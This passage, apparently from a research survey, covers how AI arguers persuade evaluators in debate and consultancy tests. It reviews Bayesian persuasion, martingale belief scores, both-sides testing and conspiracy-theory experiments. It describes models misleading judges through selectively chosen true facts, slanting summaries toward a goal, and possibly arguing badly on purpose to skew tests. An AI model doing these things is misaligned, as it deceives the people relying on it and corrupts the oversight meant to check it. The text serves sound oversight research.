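Stopping early does not harm the evaluator as long as she sees everything that came up before the arguer stopped. The arguer does harm her by deleting unfavourable results.

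### When the evaluator does not know what the arguer left out

The benchmark assumes that the evaluator knows how the arguer selected the evidence, has an accurate prior, and can work out what the evidence implies. Real evaluators often fall short on all three.

Suppose a forensic test flags every guilty defendant and one in ten innocent defendants. With a prior of 30%, a judge who sees one positive result should be 81% sure of guilt. But suppose the prosecutor ran ten such tests, whose errors are independent, and showed her only one positive result. At least one test will flag an innocent defendant 65% of the time, so she would be this confident about 65% of innocent defendants, rather than the 10% she expects. If she had known that he would run ten tests and show her any positive result, she would have put guilt at about 40% and acquitted. Everything he told her was true, so an instruction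 to use only true facts, such as researchers gave the model in some of the conspiracy experiments, would not prevent this.

Language models are vulnerable to such selection. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models true fragments about news events, chosen and arranged to suggest rumours that the fragments did not establish. Twelve models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, the fragments placed a police officer at the start of an attack and later reported his death, and a model concluded that he had been the first victim. Acceptance stayed above 50% with a majority vote of five runs, or when another model reviewed the runs' reports together with the fragments, presumably because the runs and the reviewing model all relied on the same selection.

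Hu and colleagues also built artificial worlds in which they could check what the fragments supported. Fragments that gave valid support produced much the same pattern of belief changes as fragments that only prompted a guess. So a tester can't tell whether evidence supports a claim by measuring how much it moves the evaluator. Checking for direct support worked better. A program that did this and gave the models the result raised the accuracy of their decisions by 5.6 to 29 percentage points.

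A model given a goal can slant a summary without leaving facts out. In *JANUS* (2026), Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three unfavourable facts about a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution that wanted, for example, more customers. The goal hardly affected which facts the models included, but it did affect their order and wording. The share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 4 to 17 percentage points, and every model's language became more flattering to the goal. A cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A rational evaluator would reach the same conclusion from either summary, since the facts are the same. *JANUS* did not measure the summaries' effect on readers, so it doesn't show how far a real evaluator would move. It was also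 easy for the models to include every fact, since there were only six.

A debater's choice among true statements can matter even when the verdict is correct. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debater who honestly wins a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, but picks evidence that hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide. They prove a version of this for a formal model of debate. One side reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. A small, consistent bias in the reports escapes challenge and barely affects who wins, but over many steps it can reveal a great deal about a second question. Letting the opponent challenge the average error over recent steps catches smaller biases but gives the judge more work.

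The paper contains no experiment, and its theorems concern how much the judge could learn about the second question, not whether she ends up with a false belief about it. It still gives testers a reason to ask evaluators about related claims as well as the one under debate. For example, an evaluator may correctly believe that the bridge is unsafe but also have picked up an unfounded view of who is at fault.

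### When the prior is wrong

Suppose that only 10 of 100 defendants are guilty but the judge still believes that 30 are. The prosecutor's original investigation points to guilt for all 10 guilty defendants and for about 39 of the 90 innocent ones. The judge convicts about 49 people and thinks that half of them are guilty, when only about one in five is.

The judge still convicts three in seven innocent defendants. The proof about stopping uses her own prior and the probabilities of the evidence, not the real proportion of guilty defendants. A tester who wants to compare an evaluator with the limit should therefore ask for her prior before the argument starts and use it as p. To work out what share of the claims she accepts are true, the tester also needs to know what share of all such claims are true.

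### Supplying an interpretation

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge knows how likely each result is if the defendant is guilty and if he is innocent. Many evaluators don't know this and rely on the arguer to tell them what the evidence means. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study arguers who offer only interpretations of facts that everyone already has.

Their example is an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every probability of success equally likely. In truth, the entrepreneur's chances have been the same throughout, so the investor should expect the sixth startup to succeed with probability 57%. But the entrepreneur says that things changed after the second failure and only the last three results count, which would make the probability 80%.

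The investor believes whichever of the two stories makes the record more probable. A constant chance of success would produce this exact sequence 1.7% of the time, and a change after the second startup would produce it 8.3% of the time. He therefore believes the story of a change, which is false, because it makes the record five times as probable. He forgets that the entrepreneur picked the moment of change after seeing the results. If he had given even odds to there having been a change at all, and treated the four possible moments as equally likely, he would have put the probability of a change at about 70%.

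This kind of persuasion has limits too. In another of their examples, Pat thinks that 20% of investment funds are good, and he will buy one only if he is at least 50% sure it is good. He sees a fund with high past returns. By his own understanding of the market, 35% of funds have high returns, and this one has a 43% chance of being good. A broker might claim that only good funds have high returns. But then only 20% of funds would have high returns, which fits what Pat has seen less well than his own view does, so he rejects the claim. Any story he accepts must make high returns at least 35% likely, so no story can raise his belief above 0.20/0.35, or 57%, which is still enough to make him buy.

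An opponent who supplies the true interpretation does not always help. The investor already had the true story and dropped it, because random data often fit some false pattern better. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition pushes persuaders towards stories that make the data look unsurprising, which gives people little reason to change their minds. A debate might therefore protect an evaluator from being misled but also stop her learning much. An evaluator who borrows her interpretations can end up worse off than if she had heard nothing, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge never does worse on average for listening. According to Aina's *Tailored Stories*, the arguer doesn't need to know what the evaluator has observed, since it can offer her interpretations for each thing she might see.

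### Evaluators who misapply Bayes' rule

Mistakes in reasoning can help or hurt the arguer. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that a persuader does worst with an audience that never changes its mind and best with one that believes whatever it hears. If a judge moves only half as far from her prior as she should, raising her probability of guilt from 30% to 50% takes evidence that would move a rational judge to 70%. The prosecutor can then convict at most 18% of innocent defendants, compared with 43% under a rational judge. A judge who ignores the prior and starts every case at 50% will convict everyone, even if the investigation reveals nothing. An evaluator who treats several reports of the same fact as independent lets the arguer get almost everything it wants.

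Tests with AI evaluators have to allow for such errors. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models judging between prosecution and defence come fairly close to Bayes' rule but depart from it in predictable ways, even when told to follow it. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models learning from a series of experiments drifted far from the correct probabilities after only a few, though turning on reasoning helped considerably. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that models' updating gets worse as an interaction goes on, which is a reason to be careful with long debates.

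### Testing whether belief changes are predictable

Comparing an evaluator with the limit on false claims requires ground truth, but another test does not. If a rational evaluator's belief is as likely to be too high as too low given what she knows, nobody should be able to predict from her prior alone which way it will move on average. Such a belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value.

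He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a regression. For each question they record the belief before and after a stretch of reasoning, b_prior and b_post, and fit

b_post − b_prior = β₀ + β₁ × b_prior + ε,

where ε is the part of the change that the prior does not predict. The Martingale Score is the slope β₁. For a rational reasoner it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to beliefs which start low, so the reasoner is digging in. With a score of 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% will on average gain 6 percentage points more than one that starts at 20%. A negative score means that beliefs tend to swing back from where they started.

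He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, opinions from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning and estimated the belief at each step. When the models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject gave a positive score. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions, and these effects can build up over a long chain of reasoning. Telling the models to think critically made hardly any difference.

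When a model debated a copy of itself, none of the 18 scores for forecasting debates differed significantly from zero, but all 18 for debates about papers were positive. On forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with less accurate predictions. When models reasoned alone, a score of 0.04 corresponded to forecasts worse than answering 50% every time. For papers, He and colleagues did not find this link, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth.

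Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* that errors in measuring belief can distort the score. If the prior is measured too high, the measured change in belief will be too low, which lowers the slope. For a rational reasoner, the expected score is then −σ²/(V + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and V is the variance of the true beliefs. In their simulation, a perfectly rational reasoner scored −0.035. Such errors would have lowered the scores that He and colleagues found, so they cannot explain why those scores were positive.

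The correction uses an earlier reading, whose error is unrelated to the errors in the later ones. The slope becomes the covariance of the belief change with that earlier reading, divided by the covariance of the prior with the same reading. This brought the simulated reasoner's score to 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a persuasion test, the tester could ask for the evaluator's belief twice before the argument, although a person who remembers her first answer may repeat it along with its error.

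Even after the correction, the five models that Akke and colleagues studied had negative scores. These models chose chemistry and biology experiments, received new results after each round, and overreacted to them. The models studied by He and colleagues had only their own reasoning to work with. The same type of evaluator may therefore hold too firmly to its existing view when it reasons alone, but overreact when it receives new evidence.

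An evaluator can reason well and still get a nonzero score. Under her own probabilities, her beliefs are a martingale, meaning that she expects no change on average, but the tester chooses which claims she sees. If every claim in the test is true, a rational evaluator's confidence should rise a lot on claims she thought unlikely and has little room to rise on claims she already thought likely, so her score will usually be negative.

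An evaluator can score zero and still reason badly. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes the martingale property as a necessary condition for Bayesian learning, and several kinds of bad evaluator can meet it or appear to. An evaluator who never changes her mind scores zero. An evaluator who adds ten percentage points to her belief in any claim that someone argues for also scores zero, because the increase is the same whatever her prior. Her error affects the intercept β₀ but not the slope, so a tester worried about gullibility should report both numbers. A third evaluator tosses a coin after each argument to decide whether to raise or lower her belief by ten points. Her slope and intercept are both zero on average, so a tester can detect her only by using questions whose answers the tester knows.

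## Running the both-sides test

A both-sides test has an arguer defend the true answer to some people and the false answer to others, to estimate how often it succeeds with each. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the effort goes into making sure that the two sides differ only in whether the answer being defended is true.

### The procedure

The tester begins with questions that have one true and one false answer, preferably questions that evaluators find hard. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, wrote 30 such questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and had 90 students answer them without help. The students got 47% right on average, but individual questions ranged from 19% to 88%. A trial like this shows which questions people can already answer, and which have a false answer that most people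 favor before hearing any argument.

Good false answers take effort to produce. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, had a language model invent them for school arithmetic problems. They asked for mistakes of understanding, such as subtracting two numbers in the wrong order, and told the model to reject any answer that was obviously false. An evaluator can rule out a negative height, for example, without judging an argument.

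Next, the tester keeps the model, its tools, its word limit and its instructions the same, and changes only the assigned answer. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) also changed the instructions. They told one copy of a model to explain the correct answer neutrally and another to defend a false answer with forceful, emotional language. When the false answer won, the forceful style could have been the reason, so their experiment does not show whether the model argues better for truths or for falsehoods.

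The instructions should also state whether the arguer may make things up, as Jones and colleagues explicitly allowed. Allowing invented facts does not necessarily make an arguer more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), telling the model Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information made it less accurate but did not significantly increase its persuasiveness.

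The tester then assigns sides at random, without telling the evaluators which side they will hear. The arguer should defend both answers to every question, because some answers are easier to defend whether or not they are true. If two arguers take turns, the tester must also vary who speaks first. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the evaluator strongly favoured the second speaker in five of six pairings of models.

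Different people have to hear the two sides, because hearing the first case affects how a person judges the second. AI evaluators make this easier, since the tester can start a new copy with no memory of the first case.

Asking each person about several questions saves money, but the assistant's record can then affect the results. Jones and colleagues gave each participant five conversations with the same assistant and, in their first experiment, revealed the correct answer after each one. Among people who disagreed with it, an assistant that always defended true answers persuaded 80% in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. One that always defended false answers fell from 56% to 35%. By the fourth conversation, people were partly judging the assistant's record, so comparing its success with true and false answers would no longer have isolated the effect of its arguments. Testers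 can avoid this problem by using only the first conversation, or a later one in which they pick the side at random regardless of the record, as Jones and colleagues did with the fifth. Carro and colleagues avoided it by showing each person only one debate.

Evaluators state their probabilities before and after the argument. The initial probabilities show whether the two groups started in the same place. They also help the tester interpret changes of mind, because someone who is nearly undecided may switch answers for no particular reason. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the assistant's success with the probability that each participant had initially assigned to the other answer. This averaged 40% on questions that people were unsure about and was about 3% on questions they had answered confidently. An assistant that won over 61% of the unsure participants had therefore achieved less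 than it might seem.

Finally, the tester computes the persuasion gap for each question. This is the average probability evaluators assigned to the true answer after hearing the case for it, minus the average probability other evaluators assigned to the false answer after hearing the case for that answer. If the average gap over enough questions is positive, the arguer has a truth advantage. The tester can compare changes in belief instead of final levels, which matters when the truth seems improbable at first.

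### Agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues wanted a single number for comparing procedures such as debate and consultancy. They suppose that an arguer earns the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator ends up giving its answer. The agent score difference is what it earns by defending the true answer minus what it earns by defending the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false).

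Here p(true) is the evaluator's probability for the true answer after the arguer has defended it, and p(false) is her probability for the false answer after the arguer has defended that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because the evaluator judges each defense separately. A score of zero means the arguer is equally persuasive for either answer, and a negative score means it is more persuasive for the false one.

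The score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.4 against 0.3 also gives 0.29, although the difference is half as large. An average can also hide bad cases. Suppose evaluators end at 0.9 against 0.6 on nine questions and at 0.4 against 0.8 on a tenth. The average score is still 0.30, even though the falsehood did twice as well as the truth on the tenth question. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst scores as well as the average, because a single mistake, such as approving one dangerous piece of code, may cause a disaster.

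Most earlier experiments measured how often the evaluator was right. To show the problem with this measure, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a procedure called OpenTrust, in which the arguer chooses which answer to defend and the evaluator always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose on a sample of arithmetic problems, it defended the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An evaluator using OpenTrust would therefore have been right more than 90% of the time, but only because the model usually chose the correct answer. She would have believed the false answer just as fully if the model had defended it, so p(true) and p(false) are both 1 and the agent score difference is zero.

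Accuracy is less misleading when the tester assigns the sides and makes the arguer defend true and false answers equally often. If the arguer persuades the evaluator of a share T of the true answers and a share F of the false ones, she is right about T of the true answers and 1 − F of the false ones. Her accuracy is the average of the two, (T + 1 − F)/2, so the gap between the arguer's success rates, T − F, is twice her accuracy minus 1. For example, human evaluators were 74% accurate in the consultancies about short stories, which corresponds to a gap of 48 percentage points. This conversion does not work if the arguer chooses its own side.

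A simultaneous debate tests both sides at once. Two copies of the same model defend the two answers, writing their arguments for each round at the same time. If the tester swapped the copies' assignments, the evaluator would read the same transcript, apart from the order of the speeches. A single set of her probabilities therefore gives both terms of the score, with p(false) equal to 1 − p(true).

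Showing both sides to the same evaluator requires fewer evaluators, but it tests whether the false side can persuade someone who is also reading the case against it. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually hear only one side, so a tester who wants to know how well they would cope has to show each side to a separate group of evaluators.

### A first comparison of procedures

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried their measure on 100 school arithmetic problems. The evaluator was GPT-4o mini, a small model. The arguers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek V3. For the results, they replaced the logarithm with a score based on squared errors, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. On this scale, 0 means no gap and 2 is the largest possible gap.

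| What the evaluator received | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| A debate | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| No advice | 1.24 |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 |
| A consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The score without advice is high because the evaluator could solve many of the problems alone. It corresponds to an average probability of about 81% for the right answer. A simultaneous debate raised this to about 85%, a modest gain on only 100 questions. All the models are now long out of date.

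Consultancy did much worse than no advice. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that letting the judge ask questions gives the consultant more chances to manipulate it, since a single argument with no questions did far less harm. But the instructions also differed. The consultant's instructions said that its only goal was to convince the judge and that it did not matter whether its arguments were correct, while the other arguers were told to look for a plausible reading of the question that would make their answer right. Both sides of each consultancy had the same instructions, so its small gap fairly measures that procedure, but it does not show how much of the damage came from the conversation itself.

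### Whether the gap survives stronger arguers

A truth advantage found with today's models might disappear as models become more persuasive. The tester can check for this by running the test with arguers of different strength and seeing how the advantage changes. This requires a measure of strength that does not depend on which answers are true.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used each debater's average score over the two sides, giving more weight to the side that scored higher. They found that debaters with a higher average also had a larger gap between the two sides. In a simultaneous debate, however, the false side's probability is one minus the true side's, so the average and the gap are both calculated from the same number. Some of the correlation therefore follows from the definitions.

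*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had earlier used a better method. The researchers gave language models science-fiction stories that the evaluators could not read, much as in the study with human experts. They made 20 debaters from four models, strengthening some by having them write several versions of each argument and keep the one that another model judged most persuasive. The debaters then competed in a tournament with GPT-4 Turbo as the evaluator.

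Khan and colleagues summarised the results in Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping answers the second time, so a debater's overall rating did not depend on which answers were correct. Khan and colleagues then used the correct answers to give each debater separate ratings for defending true and false answers. The rating for true answers was generally higher, and the difference grew with the debater's overall rating. On a new set of questions, debates between copies of a stronger model also led the evaluator to the right answer more often.

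In consultancy, by contrast, as Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive, those with false answers improved more than those with true answers, and the evaluator's accuracy fell. They suggest that the models' original training had already made them better at defending correct answers than incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect ones.

Human evaluators were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies, compared with 76% and 54% for AI evaluators. The conversion above gives a gap in consultancies of 56 points for human evaluators but only 8 for AI evaluators. Khan and colleagues limited both kinds of transcript to 900 words, so the amount of reading does not explain the advantage of debate.

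These results depended on a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater with the false answer could have made up a different story, and the evaluator could not have noticed. The stronger arguers also knew no more than the weaker ones, since all had the same text. Stronger future models may have knowledge or reasoning abilities that nobody can verify with a quotation.

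A year later, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen models as both debaters and evaluators. It measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better evaluators but only about as successful at debating as less capable ones. Results were similar on two other sets of questions. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, performance in both roles changed little with ability.

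Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' results to stay level because debate sets them against each other. If both improve, their gains may cancel out. This is less encouraging than the earlier finding that stronger debaters help the evaluator, but in both cases they do not make her worse. It is weak evidence either way, since each set had only 20 questions.

Engels and colleagues also used their fitted trends to estimate the chance of successful oversight if the arguers were 400 rating points more capable than the evaluator. Their estimate was 51.7%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The weakest and strongest models they tested were only 274 points apart, so the estimate extends the trends well beyond the data. It still shows that truth can have a stable advantage among well-matched models but almost none when the evaluator is far less capable than the arguers.

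### When the arguer defends the false side badly

In all these experiments, a model defended false answers because someone told it to. It may defend them less well than a model whose own goal was to deceive people, or one that mistook the false answer for the true one. The test would then show an advantage for true answers that does not exist outside the laboratory. A model might also argue badly on purpose, and the risk of this is greater if developers train on the results.

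An arguer sometimes concedes. Jones and colleagues dropped six questions from their last experiment because the assistant had conceded to participants most often on those questions. A tester should count concessions separately for each side. If most of the gap in persuasion between the true and false sides comes from the arguer abandoning false answers, the gap shows little about whether evaluators could have resisted an arguer who kept defending them.

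*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* tests whether models argue better for what they believe. The researchers put 300 moral and other contentious questions to four models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. They asked each model every question five times, took its most common answer as its belief, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently. When the models defended what they believed, all four had higher Elo ratings in debates and won more often as consultants.

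The questions had no correct answers, so truth could not explain any effect of a model's belief on its success. In an ordinary both-sides test, a capable model will usually believe the true answer, and some of its advantage when arguing for that answer may come from the belief. That advantage would not protect an evaluator from a model that sincerely believed a false answer.

Another possible explanation is that the evaluator, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared many of the debaters' beliefs. The debaters would then have done better when defending those beliefs even if they argued no more skilfully. The evaluator tended to choose the same answer to a question no matter which models were debating it, and the paper takes this as a sign that the evaluator's own beliefs had a large influence. GPT-5's ratings also fit this explanation. When it compared single arguments without knowing what their author believed,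 it rated those that went against the author's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. The experiment therefore shows that models are more successful with positions they believe, but it does not show whether they argue better for them.

People are not consistently better at defending what they believe either. In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned some participants an answer to argue for, regardless of what they had said earlier. These persuaders succeeded about equally often whether they were defending their own earlier answer or the opposite one. But those defending a false answer succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 26% if they had originally chosen the true one. Those defending a true answer succeeded 56% of the time if they had originally chosen it and 74% if they had originally chosen the false one. The figures come from only 123 conversations,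 and the pattern was of borderline statistical significance. Still, the success rate for true answers was 48 points higher than for false ones when persuaders argued against their earlier answers, and 13 points higher when they argued for them, so a test that ignores what arguers believe could give very different results depending on who takes part.

One remedy is to ask the arguer for its own answer first and to include questions it gets wrong. The tester can then separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief. If true answers lose their persuasive advantage when the arguer believes the false answer, that advantage came from the arguer's honesty or knowledge, and the evaluator contributed little to it.

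In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) go further and never assign a side. They argue that making a consultant defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look weaker than it is. In their experiment, a model solves a programming or logic problem and defends its own solution, while a critic says whether it agrees. The evaluator still sees many wrong answers, because the models solved only 60% to 74% of the problems on their own. Adding the critic helped the evaluator in three of five pairings of models, including recent ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and made no difference in the other two.

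Using a model's real mistakes means it doesn't have to pretend to believe a falsehood, but it does not show how well the model could deceive deliberately. A tester worried about deception should also assign the model false claims to defend, and try to strengthen its arguments for them. In the consultancy results of Khan and colleagues, the false side gained most when they selected for persuasiveness.

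Weak arguing can also make the gap too small. In the same study, when human evaluators chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater with the correct answer had argued poorly, usually by choosing bad quotations. Reading transcripts from both sides before interpreting a gap can show whether weak arguing affected it.

### When nobody knows the answer

People most need help with questions whose answers nobody knows. A tester can have an arguer defend both answers to such a question, but can't compute the persuasion gap, because that requires knowing which answer is true.

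Suppose a doctor wants to know whether it is safe to combine two drugs that nobody has tested together. She has a model argue to one colleague that the combination is safe and a fresh copy argue to another that it is dangerous. Both colleagues start out 50% sure the combination is safe. After hearing the arguments, the first is 80% sure it is safe and the second is 80% sure it is dangerous. Since the model can make either answer convincing, the doctor should abstain, which means keeping her original probability and looking for other evidence, such as a laboratory test.

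If only one colleague had been convinced, the doctor still wouldn't know whether that colleague's answer was true. It might be, or it might be the one that doctors already find plausible, or the model might have defended the other answer badly. Earlier tests on questions with known answers can help her choose between these explanations, but only if the new question is similar enough to those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a procedure may work well only in subjects where ground truth is available, which are also the only subjects where anyone can test it.

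In a debate, one evaluator sees both cases and can abstain when she is not confident enough. The tester can set the confidence threshold using questions with known answers. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained and 94% of the verdicts on them were correct. At every threshold they tried, verdicts were more accurate after debates than after consultancies.

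The same rule worked less well on the unfamiliar topics that Carro and colleagues used, where evaluators had no verified quotations. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. Raising the threshold to 85% increased accuracy only to 75% and left 28% of the verdicts.

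## What both-sides tests have found with human evaluators

Several teams have had the same AI system try to persuade people of both true and false conclusions. When people were unsure of the answer, the true side had little or no advantage. It had a larger advantage under certain conditions, some of which had little to do with people's ability to tell a good argument from a bad one.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

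In the conspiracy experiments mentioned earlier, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each participant then discussed the theory with a chatbot instructed to argue either that it was true or that it was false, and rated their belief again.

The first of the four experiments used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had trained not to refuse requests. The instructions allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o. Neither experiment found a detectable difference between the two sides.

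The average effects of the two sides were about equal, but large changes of mind were more common on the true side (16% of people, against 7% on the false side). More of the false side's effect must therefore have come from small and moderate changes. If people act only when they are nearly certain, the difference in large changes could matter more than the averages.

Participants' opinions of the arguments would have misled a tester. Those who heard the case for the theory rated the model's arguments as stronger, more informative and more collaborative than did those who heard the case against it. They also trusted AI more afterward.

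### Models that will not lie

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The case against the theories remained as effective as before, but the case for them now raised belief by only 4.55 points.

Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model was supposed to promote the theory but made no real attempt to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model followed its instructions, it kept 64% of the standard version's effect.

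True statements can support a false conclusion, as in the prosecutor's selective report of his forensic tests, so checking each statement for accuracy can miss the problem. In all three experiments, most of the false side's claims were accurate. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third.

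The fourth experiment returned to allowing invented evidence and compared four newer models. Three of them usually did as they were told:

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when doing so | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | 16.1 | 25.3 |

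Averaged over these three models, the two sides were again almost equal, at about 20 points each. Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief in the theories the most, but three models are too few to show that lying doesn't help.

By contrast, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory it was told to promote in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people the model was meant to convince. The resulting persuasion gap is very large, but, like a gap produced by concessions, it is weak evidence about whether people could resist a more obedient model.

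### Private beliefs and public posts

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After the case against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. The case for the theory had much less effect. Even with Claude and Grok, the share who would post in its favour rose by less than 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant.

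The researchers suggest that people are careful about spreading claims that may turn out to be false, partly to protect their reputations. The difference was just as large among people whose private belief had not moved towards the model's side. If other people will see the evaluators' verdicts, the true side may therefore do better because the evaluators are cautious, even if both sides have persuaded them equally.

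### Correcting the false claims

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o, given the whole conversation and the first model's instructions, rebutted the false claims. On average, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also talked to the correcting model, and their belief stayed lower. Correction therefore produced a difference between the two sides that the original conversations had not.

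The correcting model had a lot of help, though. It was given text showing that the earlier model was allowed to lie, and the participants had just confirmed that they understood they had probably heard falsehoods. These results don't show how well it would have done as an ordinary critic, without being told which side was dishonest.

### Whether a conspiracy theory is a good stand-in for a falsehood

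The participants chose the theories themselves, and the researchers treated the case against each one as the true side. That is reasonable for the claim that the Moon landings were faked, but the theories also included the idea that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which nobody has shown to be false. If truth helps an arguer, counting true or unresolved claims as false would make its advantage look smaller than it is.

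The two sides also differ in form, because the false side always says that someone hid something, while the true side usually defends the official account. A model that is allowed to invent evidence can more easily make up a leaked memo that supports a plot than something that proves there was no plot. Any advantage from telling one kind of story will look like an effect of truth or falsehood. The experiments do show that a model can move undecided people about as easily towards claims that most experts reject as away from them. Questions with known answers are a better test of whether truth itself makes a difference.

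### Persuasion in a paid quiz

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people to answer ten two-choice questions each and rewarded correct answers. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money by persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one.

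| Persuader | Right answers after arguments for the right answer | Right answers after arguments for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People working alone got 70.2% right.

Claude's arguments did not add to the lead that right answers already had. People working alone chose the right answer 70.2% of the time and the wrong answer 29.8% of the time, a gap of 40.4 points. When Claude argued for the right answer, people chose it 82.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than when working alone. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 44.9% of the time, an increase of 15.1 points. Claude's apparent truth advantage, the gap between 82.4% and 44.9%, was therefore 37.5 points, slightly less than the gap without its arguments.

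That comparison is also somewhat unfair to the truth, because there were fewer wrong answers to correct than right answers to spoil. On balance, Claude corrected about 41% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, so truth had an advantage by this measure. Both calculations use the same data, and the choice between them depends on how firmly people held their right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues recommend using questions that people get right about half the time without help, for which the two measures would agree.

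The same problem affects the comparison with human persuaders. Participants agreed with Claude more often than with the humans, by 3.5 points when both argued for the right answer and by 10.3 points when both argued for the wrong one. A second model, DeepSeek V3, was significantly more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues point out that the questions may have left too little room for improvement when persuaders argued for the right answer, so these results don't necessarily show that AI is especially good at deception.

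They also looked for what made Claude more persuasive. In a typical chat, Claude wrote 70 words and a human wrote 14. Claude also used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely", which an arguer can use just as easily for a false answer. Statistically, these words accounted for part of its advantage, although the researchers did not vary them experimentally.

### When confidence protects people

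Jones and colleagues used the reasoning questions described earlier. To measure the effect of truth, they combined the 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and the participant could not tell from its track record whether it was right this time. The models succeeded 81% of the time when arguing for a true answer and 71% when arguing for a false one.

Most of the difference came from people who had been confident. On the scale that Jones and colleagues used, 0 means a pure guess and 100 means certainty. Their statistical model gives these success rates:

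| Participant's initial confidence | Persuading someone who was wrong of the truth | Persuading someone who was right of a falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83% | 82% |
| 90 | 77% | 60% |

Confidence protected right answers much more than wrong ones, so the confident people were not simply more stubborn. A likely explanation is that people who are right for good reasons can compare a false argument with what they know, while people who are wrong have less knowledge to weigh against a true one. Even so, participants were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence. Participants who liked thinking hard were harder to persuade but, surprisingly, those who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were not.

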